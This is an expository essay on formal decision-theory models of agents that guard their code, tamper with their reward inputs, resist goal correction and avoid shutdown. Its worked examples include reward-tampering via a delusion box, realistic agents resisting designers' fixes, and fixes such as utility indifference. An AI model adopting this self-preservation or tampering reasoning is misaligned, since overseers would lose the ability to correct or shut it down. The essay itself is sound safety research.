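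The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least P per step, since it pays 1 if the box is real. Not trying it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if every world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

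P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work pays 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box.

The goal-seeking agent has the box display the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if that is quicker than succeeding. The prediction-seeking agent has it display something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

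### Why the reward-seeker guards its code

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 if not. They argue that the reward-seeking agent behaves the same way once it has a delusion box and can lose its code. Their argument covers a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0. In this case, the box can also change the reward that the agent sees without hiding the rest of the world.

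The original code keeps the box at 1 while it is running, so the reward is 1 at every step, but it drops to 0 if the simpleton takes over. The reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility, which is defined as 1 when the original code is in place and 0 otherwise. Since both agents look the same distance ahead, the same policy is best for both.

Suppose a reward-seeker can either take a risky job or hide. In the job, it earns a reward of 0.8 per step and expects to last 10 steps before something overwrites its code. If it hides, it earns 0.1 per step and expects to last 50 steps.

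| | Risky job | Hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the delusion box | 8 | 5 | risky job |
| With the box showing 1 at every step | 10 | 50 | hiding |

Without the box, the agent weighs the reward from each step against the number of steps it will get. The box makes the reward the same at every step, so the agent only has to compare the number of steps.

The result depends on what replaces the code. The reward-seeker guards its code only as a means to reward, so it would accept a different program that also kept the box at 1. The survival agent would lose everything if that program took over. Ring and Orseau's argument also assumes that the agent already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but do not prove it.

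Guarding its code can also keep an agent from learning, as fear of the harmless button did in the earlier example. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment erases the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, so it will not find out if the action becomes harmless.

The other agents have more mixed reasons to survive. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker cannot watch for threats while using the box, because using it means replacing their view of the world. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal honestly. The knowledge-seeker needs working code to learn anything, but it must also keep meeting things it did not expect. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best design for a general AI, since it alone does what its utility function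 was meant to make it do. That conclusion concerns only self-deception, and an agent that wants to learn as much as possible could still do a great deal of harm in finding things out.

### An agent computed by its world

In the 2011 model, the agent's code is in the world, but an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the outside computer. The agent begins as a string of bits in the world, and the world's laws then determine what those bits do. It gets only as much memory and computing time as its surroundings allow.

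The usual exchange of actions and observations disappears from the mathematics. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, π₂ the contents of its part of the world at the next step, and so on. The value of a history up to a given step is

V(history) = Σ ρ(next | history) × [ γ × u(history, next) + V(history, next) ],

where the sum runs over everything that the agent's part of the world could contain next. Here ρ is the best available model of the world, u is the utility function and γ is the weight given to that step. The optimal agent is the initial program with the highest value among all programs up to some maximum length. The formula contains no choice by the agent after the start. The only choice is the designers', when they pick π₁.

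Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and a certain pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. To survive, that square may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them.

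But the best program may not need any beliefs about its own persistence. Suppose one square contains a program that predicts the paths of gliders and dodges them, and its heart lasts 300 steps on average. Another contains no predictions, only a ring of cells that happens to stop most gliders, and its heart lasts 500 steps, so the formula selects the ring. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function defines the best program but need not appear anywhere inside it. Beliefs about persistence may likewise exist only in the designers' model ρ, which has to predict whether the heart will survive.

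The agent's boundary is also unclear. Once the grid runs, the heart may drift out of its original square, and cells from outside may take part in the computation. After the first step, πₜ is only the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring ask whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or something else, and leave the question open. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of an agent inside its world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. It defines exactly what a designer should maximise, but reveals very little about what the resulting program would believe or do.

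### Agents that predict their own actions

A less drastic approach keeps the planner but gives it a model that includes the planner itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are "universes", each covering both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and uses both as evidence about which universe it is in. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can represent the hypothesis that a falling anvil changes what it does next.

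An agent can also use predictions about itself to predict other agents. If two programs came from the same base model, what one does is evidence of what the other will do. This link is stronger if the agent initially treats simpler universes as more likely, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose that each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a program that defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. Standard game theory recommends defection, which pays more whatever the other program does. Now let p be the probability that the other program makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence scores the options as

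- cooperate: 3p
- defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

and cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Between exact copies p is 1, and cooperating wins by 3 to 1.

This agent cares only about its own reward. It believes that the copy will act as it does. A program can believe this without counting the copy as itself, and vice versa.

These predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when the universe contains the agent. The framework relies on reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let programs predict other programs that are predicting them. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier version of AIXI built on such oracles, but they point out that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an offer to improve its own hardware.

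### One program and two bodies

A program that can be copied has to decide whose future rewards to count. Orseau studies this in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). The first sets up the model, in which the world contains numbered slots, similar to robot bodies, that can each hold one program. At every step, each program acts, the environment copies or deletes programs, and each remaining program then receives an observation. A program remembers its own actions and observations, but does not know which slot it is in unless an observation reveals it.

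In ordinary models, "the agent's future reward" has only one meaning. With copying it has many, and Orseau lists definitions that all work mathematically, including some absurd ones, such as counting only the rewards in the slot whose number is the tth prime at step t. He develops two main kinds of agent:

- A **copy-centred** agent counts the futures of all its direct copies equally. If it has two copies at the next step, each gets a weight of one half.
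- A **slot-centred** agent counts only what happens in one body. In one version the designer fixes the slot in advance, as if it were a bank account. In the other, the agent works out which slot it is probably in now and counts that one.

In the second paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), these agents can earn a reward by moving to another body. Suppose for now that the choice arises only once, and that the program earns 5 if it stays in its home body, while a program in the remote body earns 8. With cut-and-paste, the program moves to the remote body and leaves the home body empty. With copy-and-paste, the remote body gets the program, but the home body keeps it too. The program in the home body may then go on earning 5 or, as in Orseau's experiment, earn 0 and be deleted a step later.

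| | Home body earns | Remote body earns | Copy-centred score | Slot-centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Cut-and-paste | – | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Copy-and-paste, both keep running | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Copy-and-paste, home program deleted | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The copy-centred agent accepts cut-and-paste, but the slot-centred agent refuses it. The slot-centred agent is indifferent to being copied if its home body carries on as before.

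The copy-centred agent's scores lead to two strange choices. It prefers cut-and-paste, which earns 8 in total, to running both programs, which earns 13, because a copy that earns 5 lowers the average. It also accepts cut-and-paste but refuses copy-and-paste with deletion, although both end with one program in the remote body and none at home.

### The cost of a doomed duplicate

If the offer is repeated at every step, this difference becomes much larger. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and moving by cut-and-paste at every step is worth 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. For copy-and-paste with deletion, let V be the value of always accepting. Half the weight goes to the doomed program, which earns nothing. The other half goes to the remote program, which earns 8 and then faces the same choice again. So

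V = ½ × (8 + 0.9V), which gives V = 4/0.55 = 7.27.

The copy-centred agent stays where it is. With a reward of R for going and R′ for staying, Orseau proves that it accepts only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the remote body's reward would have to be more than 11 times the home body's, or more than 55 in this example. At γ = 0.99, it would have to be more than 101 times as large. Going only once, then staying in a body with a reward of 5, is also worse than staying home. It is worth ½ × (8 + 0.9 × 50) = 26.5, because the agent still counts a program that is about to disappear as half of its future.

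The agent plans like a machine with a hazard of 0.5, as if each copying had an even chance of killing it before the payment arrived. It divides the weight at the moment of copying, so deleting the duplicate later does not return the duplicate's half to the survivor. If it divided the weight after the deletion instead, the remote program would get all of it, and copy-and-paste would be as attractive as cut-and-paste.

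Ordinary AIXI has no concept of slots or copies, and after enough experience it accepts either procedure whenever the remote body gives more reward. If it has already gone through copy-and-paste with deletion ten times, the program that faces the eleventh offer remembers ten rewards of 8 and no deletions. The ten deleted duplicates had memories that would have counted against accepting, but those memories were lost with them, as happened with the agents that grew confident by surviving.

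A slot-centred agent that has to learn how the copying works can acquire its identity by habit. Orseau lets the agent consider every way in which the environment might assign programs to slots, gives it the same reward for staying as for teleporting, and forces it to follow one fixed policy for a long time. When the agent is then free to choose, it continues with that policy, because it counts only the possible environments in which it has always remained in its own slot. If it has teleported many times, teleporting keeps it in its slot in those environments, and in some of them staying would move it out. If it has never teleported, it stays for the same reason. The agent can't correct itself from experience, because no observation reveals which slot it is in.

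### Two readings of an equal weight

In the slides for his talk on *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), Orseau gives two interpretations of the copy-centred agent's equal weights. The agent may care about all its direct copies, or it may predict that it will become one of them, without knowing which. Under both interpretations, the remote offer is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 8 = 6.5 if both programs keep running, so we can't tell from the agent's choice which interpretation is right.

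The weights have to add up to 1 if they are the probabilities of becoming each copy, but not if they measure concern. A program could care about each of two copies as much as it would have cared about a single future self. It would then give each copy a weight of 1 and score the same offer at 13.

The second reading also needs a fact for the agent to be unsure about. After copying, there is such a fact, because the program is in one of the two bodies and may be able to find out which by looking around. Before copying, the program may already know everything that will happen in both bodies, and it is hard to say what else it could learn that would settle which one it will become. Orseau's formula has a separate term for each case. One is the probability that the program is now in a given slot, which it calculates from its memories. The other is the weight on each copy it is about to have,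 which Orseau says he arbitrarily sets to be uniform.

An agent's concern for its copies needs some limit, because otherwise the sums of their rewards can become infinite. If every program splits in two at each step, all copies count fully, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the copies' total contribution grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Every plan of this kind then has infinite value.

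Even equal weights depend on the order of copying. Suppose that a program splits into A and B, and B then splits into B1 and B2. Dividing the weight equally at each split gives A a half, and B1 and B2 a quarter each. Dividing it equally among the final programs gives each a third. If A will earn 9 and B1 and B2 will earn 3 each, the plan scores 6 under the first method and 5 under the second. An agent that could earn 5.5 by not splitting would therefore split under the first method but not under the second.

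### Parfit and weights on future systems

Orseau cites Derek Parfit's book Reasons and Persons (1984), which uses similar cases to ask what people should care about in their own survival. In one, a machine scans a person on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. The person on Earth then learns that the scan has damaged their heart and they will die within days. Parfit argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would find it terrifying, because the replica will continue the person's memories, intentions and character. He thought this psychological connection is what matters, and that no one should be troubled by the further question of whether the replica "really is" the same person.

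Identity is usually all or nothing, but psychological connections can be stronger or weaker. A person shares more memories and plans with who they will be tomorrow than with who they will be in forty years, and Parfit thought that concern for one's own future could reasonably weaken as these connections do.

For a planner, one can write this view as a set of weights. Let wⱼ be the weight that the program now gives to future system j, and let Uⱼ be what that system will earn if the program takes a given action. The program picks the action with the highest

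Σⱼ wⱼ × Uⱼ.

The formula covers all the agents discussed so far, though it is not Parfit's. The table shows how the earlier offers score under four sets of weights, with staying scoring 5 in every row.

| How the program sets its weights | Cut-and-paste | Copy-and-paste, both run | Copy-and-paste, home program deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the home body, 0 on the remote one | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Divided equally among direct copies | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
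| 1 on every copy | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| 1 on the home body, 0.6 on the remote one | 4.8 | 9.8 | 4.8 |

The third row is the closest to Parfit's view of an exact replica. A program with these weights treats cut-and-paste and copy-and-paste with deletion alike, so the duplicate due to be deleted no longer matters. But it has a reason to make as many highly rewarded copies as it can, an incentive that equal division avoids. Only the first set of weights in the table both treats the two procedures alike and avoids this incentive, because a program with those weights gains nothing from the remote body.

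The fourth row represents an imperfect transfer, for example one that loses two-fifths of the program's memory, so the remote system has a weight of 0.6. If moving means giving up its home body, the program stays, since 0.6 × 8 is less than 5. A slightly better transfer, with a weight above 0.625, would make it move. A designer could also lower the weight on purpose. Barnett's program, which identifies with one computer, is an extreme case with a weight of 0 on every other machine.

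Connections can fade even if the program never moves, for instance when it overwrites old memories or rewrites its own goals. Suppose each step preserves a fraction c of the connection. A system k steps ahead then has a weight of cᵏ, which multiplies its rewards just as a discount factor would. A perfectly patient program with a survival probability of 0.9 and a c of 0.9 values carrying on at 5.26 and the usual repair to its power supply at 5.59, the same values as for the earlier program with a discount factor of 0.9. An observer could not tell from that choice whether the program was impatient or expected to become a different agent. An offer of better memory storage would distinguish the two explanations, because it would raise c without changing the program's impatience.

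These weights differ from q, the successor's share of the work in the earlier repair example. The share q was how much a successor would achieve for the goal, while the weight w is how much of a system's achievement the program counts. If w is 0, even a successor that works perfectly adds nothing to the plan. Some experimenters have told a language model that its replacement is a new version of itself, which could in principle change either number.

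For some goals, w has no effect on the plan. The tree planter counts every standing tree, whichever machine planted it, so it would choose between cut-and-paste and copy-and-paste by predicting how many trees each would produce. It would prefer two planters to one, and would let either be deleted if that led to more trees. Which future system counts as "me" affects a plan only when the goal refers to the agent, as when a program maximises its own reward or the variable x in its own memory.

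## Whether the future agent will keep the goal and carry out the plan

The tree planter in the last section can leave the planting to any machine that still has trees as its goal. It can rely on its own future self only on the same condition. Something may change its goal while it keeps running, or it may keep the goal but never act on it. The agents in the earlier sections mostly planned as if neither would happen.

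### Three ways to value a future in which the goal can change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves. At every step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program send a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", a goal that is fully satisfied whatever happens.

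Whether the program sends the command depends on how it values its future. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of doing so:

- **Hedonistic.** The agent scores each later step by whatever goal it will have at that step.
- **Ignorant.** The agent scores later steps by its present goal, and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever it does to itself.
- **Realistic.** The agent scores later steps by its present goal, and predicts that its later actions will come from whatever policy or goal it installs.

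Suppose the program plays one game per step, wins half of its games, and has a discount factor of 0.9. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so carrying on as before is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The program can send the command during a game without losing time. Under the new goal all moves are equally good, so suppose the altered program moves at random and never wins again.

| Way of valuing the future | Keeps the chess goal | Installs "return 1" | Choice |
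|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | install |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | keep |

The hedonistic program counts 1 for every step, because its later self will score every step at 1. The ignorant program expects to keep playing as well as it does now, so the command seems to make no difference. The realistic program counts the game in progress, worth 0.5, and then endless losses.

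The ignorant program believes that its way of acting will persist, and no evidence can change that belief. The hedonistic program can correctly predict that its goal will change and still make the change. An accurate belief about whether the goal will last therefore protects the goal only if the agent evaluates the future by its current goal.

### What the theorems say and assume

Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing the goal that returns 1 is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. Utility can't exceed 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit. They also prove that two policies that differ only in a single self-modification have the same value for an ignorant agent. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer.

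The theorem about realistic agents is the one that supports goal preservation. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later installs also picks actions that are optimal by the original goal. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent installed a policy that would act badly after some percept, the old policy would have done strictly better after that percept and no worse after any other. Since the agent gives every percept a positive probability, keeping the old policy would have had a higher expected value, so installing the new one would not have been optimal.

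A realistic agent may still rewrite itself. It may install a faster version of the same program, and its goal doesn't need to include a penalty for self-modification. It may also forget how to play an opening that it will never choose, because the guarantee covers only situations that its own actions can lead to.

Everitt and colleagues concede that realistic agents perform well on their original goal almost by definition, since that goal is what they maximise. Their theorem also shows that this holds through any number of rewrites, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

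The assumptions are strong: the agent knows what each modification would do, nobody else can change its goal, and its percepts depend on its actions but not on its goal. The last assumption rules out an outsider who reads the goal and responds to it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes such an outsider, a more powerful AI that kidnaps a paperclip-maximising program and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal.

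Suppose the kidnapper will delete the chess program if it refuses the new goal, and nobody will then play chess. If the program adopts the new goal, the kidnapper will play one game per step and win 30 per cent of them. Refusing is worth 0 and giving up the present goal is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the realistic program gives it up. The program still chooses according to its present goal, but in this case replacing that goal is the better way to achieve it.

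If outsiders can change the goal at random, a realistic program accounts for that risk in its plan just as it did for the hazard. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance at each step that someone will permanently overwrite its goal, after which nothing more gets done for the old one. Spending a step on a lock that halves this risk is then worth as much as the repair that halved a hazard of 0.1. A hedonistic program would skip the lock if it expected the new goal to be as easy to satisfy as the old one.

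### Where keeping the goal does harm

Everitt and colleagues judge performance by the agent's first utility function, which may be wrong. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, a realistic agent resists. They also discuss designs that let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent of this kind would prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. Their other example is exploration, which can free an agent from a false belief like the one about the harmless button. Exploration usually lowers the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent has a reason to remove it.

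The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. A realistic chess program won't send the "return 1" command, but it might alter the chessboard software to report wins, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker used its delusion box.

After installing the new goal, the hedonistic program may be more dangerous, because it acts only to keep anyone from changing the goal back, or less dangerous, because it is indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues don't specify when each outcome would occur. By the reasoning of the earlier sections, much depends on the value the new goal assigns to steps when the program is off. If those steps also count as 1, the program has nothing to protect, but if they count as 0, it gains from every further step of running and from nothing else.

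### The timing problem

Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any capable agent to protect its goal, because a later self with the same goal will do more to achieve it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goal. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom's claim can rest only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold however odd the goal is.

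In one example from Southan and colleagues, as simplified by a critic on the forum LessWrong, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational, because she was working towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she wasn't neglecting the means to any goal of hers.

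According to what Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal and can see that the wall will not get painted. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that she will later lack a means necessary to her goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case, any failure would come only after she had lost the goal, when she would no longer be failing at something she aims to do.

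Marian's critic answers that failing to achieve a goal isn't what makes someone irrational. A painter might fail just because her ladder breaks. Marian's rationality depends on whether she took the means she believed necessary, and keeping the goal was one of them. This seems the better account of the ordinary case. If Marian had thrown away her only brush on the first evening, we would fault her for it that evening, even though she hadn't yet failed to paint the wall.

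Two positions in philosophy bear on the exchange. The first, a "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality, requires only that a person's ends, beliefs and intentions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways someone who is not taking the necessary means can restore the fit: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Marian's loss of the goal would then restore the fit as well as pressing the button would. The usual objection is that the three are not equally rational, and that dropping an inconvenient belief is plainly worse than the others. The second position, which Andreou (2023) discusses and attributes to the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, is that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If that is right, Southan and colleagues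 could be correct about each moment of Marian's two days, and she could still have been irrational over the two days together.

### The disputed step

The argument for goal preservation has four steps:

1. An agent judges its present options by its present goal.
2. A later self without that goal would do less to achieve it.
3. Keeping the goal is therefore a means to achieving it.
4. So a rational agent with the goal must keep it.

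Southan accepts the second and third steps. In the discussion on LessWrong, he says that preserving a goal normally makes success likelier and is usually rational, and he denies only that it is *required*. The dispute is therefore about the move from step 3 to step 4. It depends on whether the first step, having a goal now, commits the agent to take into account what happens after it has dropped the goal.

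Whoever writes a planner's value function must decide whether the agent scores later outcomes by its current values or by the values it will have at the time. One of Southan's critics contrasts these two kinds of agent. The first is Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which keeps its goal, and the second is their hedonistic agent, which would switch at once to a goal that is easy to satisfy. Southan accepts neither description. He holds that an agent can look ahead with its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

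That rule can also be written down, and it is less neutral than it sounds. Southan's example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it, and who considers dropping the goal before bed on Monday. Suppose friends will offer her cake on ten days, and she will forget to eat it on one of them if she keeps the goal but decline it every time if she drops the goal.

| What Ronya counts | Keeps the goal | Drops the goal | Better option |
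|---|---|---|---|
| Every cake she declines | 1 failure | 10 failures | keep |
| Cakes she declines while she has the goal | 1 failure | 0 failures | drop |
| Cakes she eats while she has the goal | 9 successes | 0 successes | keep |

If the only days that count are those on which Ronya has the goal, dropping it is worth 0, like death in Martin and colleagues' theorems. Dropping it then appeals to her only when the alternative is a run of failures. She is indifferent only if she counts failures and never forgets.

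The critics are right about the programs in this account. These programs add up utility over all future steps using a stored utility function, so the first step already includes the commitment. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* claims that an entity fixated purely on maximising a utility function, and intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter the function, will never choose that action. This narrower claim also requires that nobody rewards the change, as the ultimatum shows. Southan and colleagues' argument does count against the wider claim that rationality alone would make *any* agent guard its goal.

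Whether real systems will resemble the realistic planner is an empirical question. Southan's critic expects that they will, because people roughly resemble it, current AI systems seem to resemble it a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but replies that the argument covers only the systems people are likely to build, whereas the original aim was to say something about every possible superintelligence.

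### Trusting a later self too much

An agent whose goal is safe can still fail if it is wrong about what its later selves will do. Predicting them is hard when they are more capable than the current agent. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, because then they could have played as well as it did, but they had good reason to believe that it was searching for winning ones. *Vingean reflection* is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact choices one cannot predict, especially one's own future self. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

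A natural approach is to have the agent trust whatever its later self has proved. The procrastination paradox shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a program will run forever and gains 1 if it ever presses a certain button, no matter when. It follows a simple rule: press now, unless it can prove that it will press later. It then reasons as follows:

1. At the next step, I will follow the same rule.
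2. So I will either press the button then, or have a proof that I will press it later still.
3. Whatever my later self has proved is true.
4. Either way, I will press the button at some point after now.
5. So there is no need to press it now.

The same reasoning is available at every step, so the program never presses the button and gains nothing. The error is easy to miss because the program doesn't need to predict when it will press. A contributor to the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* locates the error in the fourth line. Each self passes the task to the next, and there is no last self to press the button.

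The third line is more dangerous than it looks. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of mathematical theories that include ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then all the theories have only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Such a theory need not contradict itself, but it can prove that the program presses the button at some step even if the only steps that would make this true are numbered with these extra numbers, which the program could never reach by counting.

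No real machine runs forever, so none will face the paradox in exactly this form. But a person immediately sees that they should press the button if they want it pressed. An agent that misses this because it trusts its later selves in the most natural way is a poor model of the reasoning that a long series of self-improving programs would need.

### What a deadline or a hazard changes

If the program has a deadline and knows that it has exactly 100 steps, then at step 100 it has no later self to rely on, so it presses. At step 99 it can prove that it will press at step 100, so it waits, and by the same reasoning it waits at every earlier step. It gains the full 1, but only if it is still running at step 100. If, unknown to the program, the machine has a hazard of 0.01 per step, its chance of reaching step 100 is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent.

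A hazard works better when the program takes it into account. If the program might stop before the next step, it can't prove that it will press later, so under the rule it presses now. A program that compares expected values also presses now, because pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1 − h, where h is the chance of stopping first, however small. A little doubt about whether its later self is reliable has the same effect.

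Waiting is harder to prevent when it increases the reward. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t, without discounting, if it does so at step t. The reward is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 and 0.9 at step 10. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

In Wyeth and Hutter's example, no best plan exists, so the fault does not lie in the agent's reasoning about its later selves. The button problem does have a best plan, which is to press at once, but the program misses it. Wyeth and Hutter trace the trouble in their example to a utility function that isn't continuous. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its utility to within any chosen margin. In their example, after a million steps of waiting, the reward could still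 be almost 1, if the agent acts next, or 0, if it never does. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy always exists if the utility function is continuous, and ordinary discounting is one way to ensure this.

With a deadline of N steps, the best plan is to act at the last one and earn 1 − 1/N. With a known hazard of h per step, the agent reaches step t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1), so it should wait one more step as long as

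(1 − h) × (1 − 1/(t + 1)) > 1 − 1/t.

Multiplying out gives h × t² < 1, or t < 1/√h, so the best time to act is the first step at or after 1/√h.

| Hazard per step | Best step to act | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 10 or 11 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 100 or 101 | 0.98 |
| 0 | none | – |

An agent loses more by underestimating the hazard than by overestimating it. If the actual hazard is 0.01 and the agent believes it is ten times higher, it acts at step 4 and earns 0.73 on average instead of 0.82. If it believes the hazard is a hundred times lower, it acts at step 100 and earns 0.37 on average. If it believes there is no hazard, it may wait until the machine fails.

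An agent can also come to hold that last belief by surviving. If the earlier agent, which was 90 per cent confident of a hazard of 0.1, received this offer at the start, it would act at step 4. After surviving 50 steps, it is about 96 per cent sure that it is safe, and its estimated hazard is falling faster than the reward for waiting shrinks. If it first receives the offer at that point, with t counted from the offer, h × t² never rises above about 0.25. At every step, the agent correctly calculates from its beliefs that waiting one more step is worth the risk, so it never acts.

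### Trusting a later self too little

An agent that expects its later selves to give up on a plan may not start it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man called Procrastinate, who could start a book review or play the computer game Farmville. If he assumes that he will play later anyway, starting a review he won't finish is pointless, so he plays now. Playing now makes him more likely to play later, which supports the assumption. If he assumes instead that he will work later, it seems best to play now and leave all the work to his future self, but doing so undermines this assumption by making him more likely to play later.

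For a planner, suppose a job has ten stages that each use up 1, and finishing all ten earns 20. The program believes that after each stage it will go on to the next with probability p, and that otherwise it will abandon the job. Starting is worth

20p⁹ − (1 + p + p² + … + p⁹).

The plan's expected net value is 10 if the program is certain that it will carry on. At p = 0.9 the value falls to 1.24, and at p = 0.85 it is −0.72, so the program does not start. It starts a ten-stage job only if p is above about 0.87, even though the prize is worth twice the work.

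The formula would be the same if p were the chance of surviving each step, but the remedies differ. If a program doubts it will finish its plan, a commitment device would help, such as a deposit it loses if it stops halfway, but a better power supply would not.

The doubt may also be unfounded. Suppose somebody else completes the first stage and hands the job to the program that believes p is 0.85. With nine stages left, going on is worth 5.45 − 5.12 = 0.33, so the program continues. It would also continue at every later stage, because the remaining work shrinks while the prize stays the same. A program that worked backwards from the last stage would discover that it would never give up, set p to 1 and start. The distrustful program doesn't do this, and its record seems to confirm its doubt, because each day it observes that it has again done no work on the job.

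Sometimes an agent is right to distrust its future self. The program that reapplied a hyperbolic discount curve at each step planned to wait for the larger reward, then took the smaller one. If such a program can predict its own reversal, it does better to choose only among plans that its later selves will carry out, even if that rules out the plan it currently prefers.

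## Designs that stop survival from steering the plan

The chess program in the earlier example guarded its power cable because

(s′ − s) × (G(on) − G(off)) > c,

where s′ − s is the rise in its chance of running tomorrow, G(on) and G(off) are tomorrow's wins with the program on and off, and c is the cost in wins tonight. A designer who wants the program to accept being switched off can change any of these quantities, or stop the planner from using them.

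The crudest method is to give the program a false belief that nothing can switch it off, so that s′ − s is zero for every action. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that such a belief may be hard to instil and that evidence could overturn it during use. If the belief lasted, it could distort others. For example, a program that knows it runs on electricity but is certain it cannot be switched off has to revise some of its beliefs about electricity. Other designs are meant to produce the same restraint while keeping the program's beliefs accurate.

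### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, changes G(off). He imagines an AI system whose motives its makers do not fully understand, and a person who stands ready to destroy it if it turns against them. If the system cares whether it is destroyed, it has a reason to interfere with that person. Armstrong removes the reason by adding a correcting term to the system's utility function, u. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the moment when the system either stops or carries on. Let U(stops) be the average utility of the worlds in which it stops, and U(runs) the average utility of the others. The new utility v equals u in the worlds where the system carries on. In the worlds where it stops,

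v = u − U(stops) + U(runs).

The subtraction removes the average value of stopping, and the addition replaces it with the value running would have had. For the chess program, U(stops) is 0 and U(runs) is 10, so being off tomorrow now counts as 10 wins. Guarding the cable gains 0.4 × (10 − 10) = 0 wins and still loses 2, so the program does not guard it.

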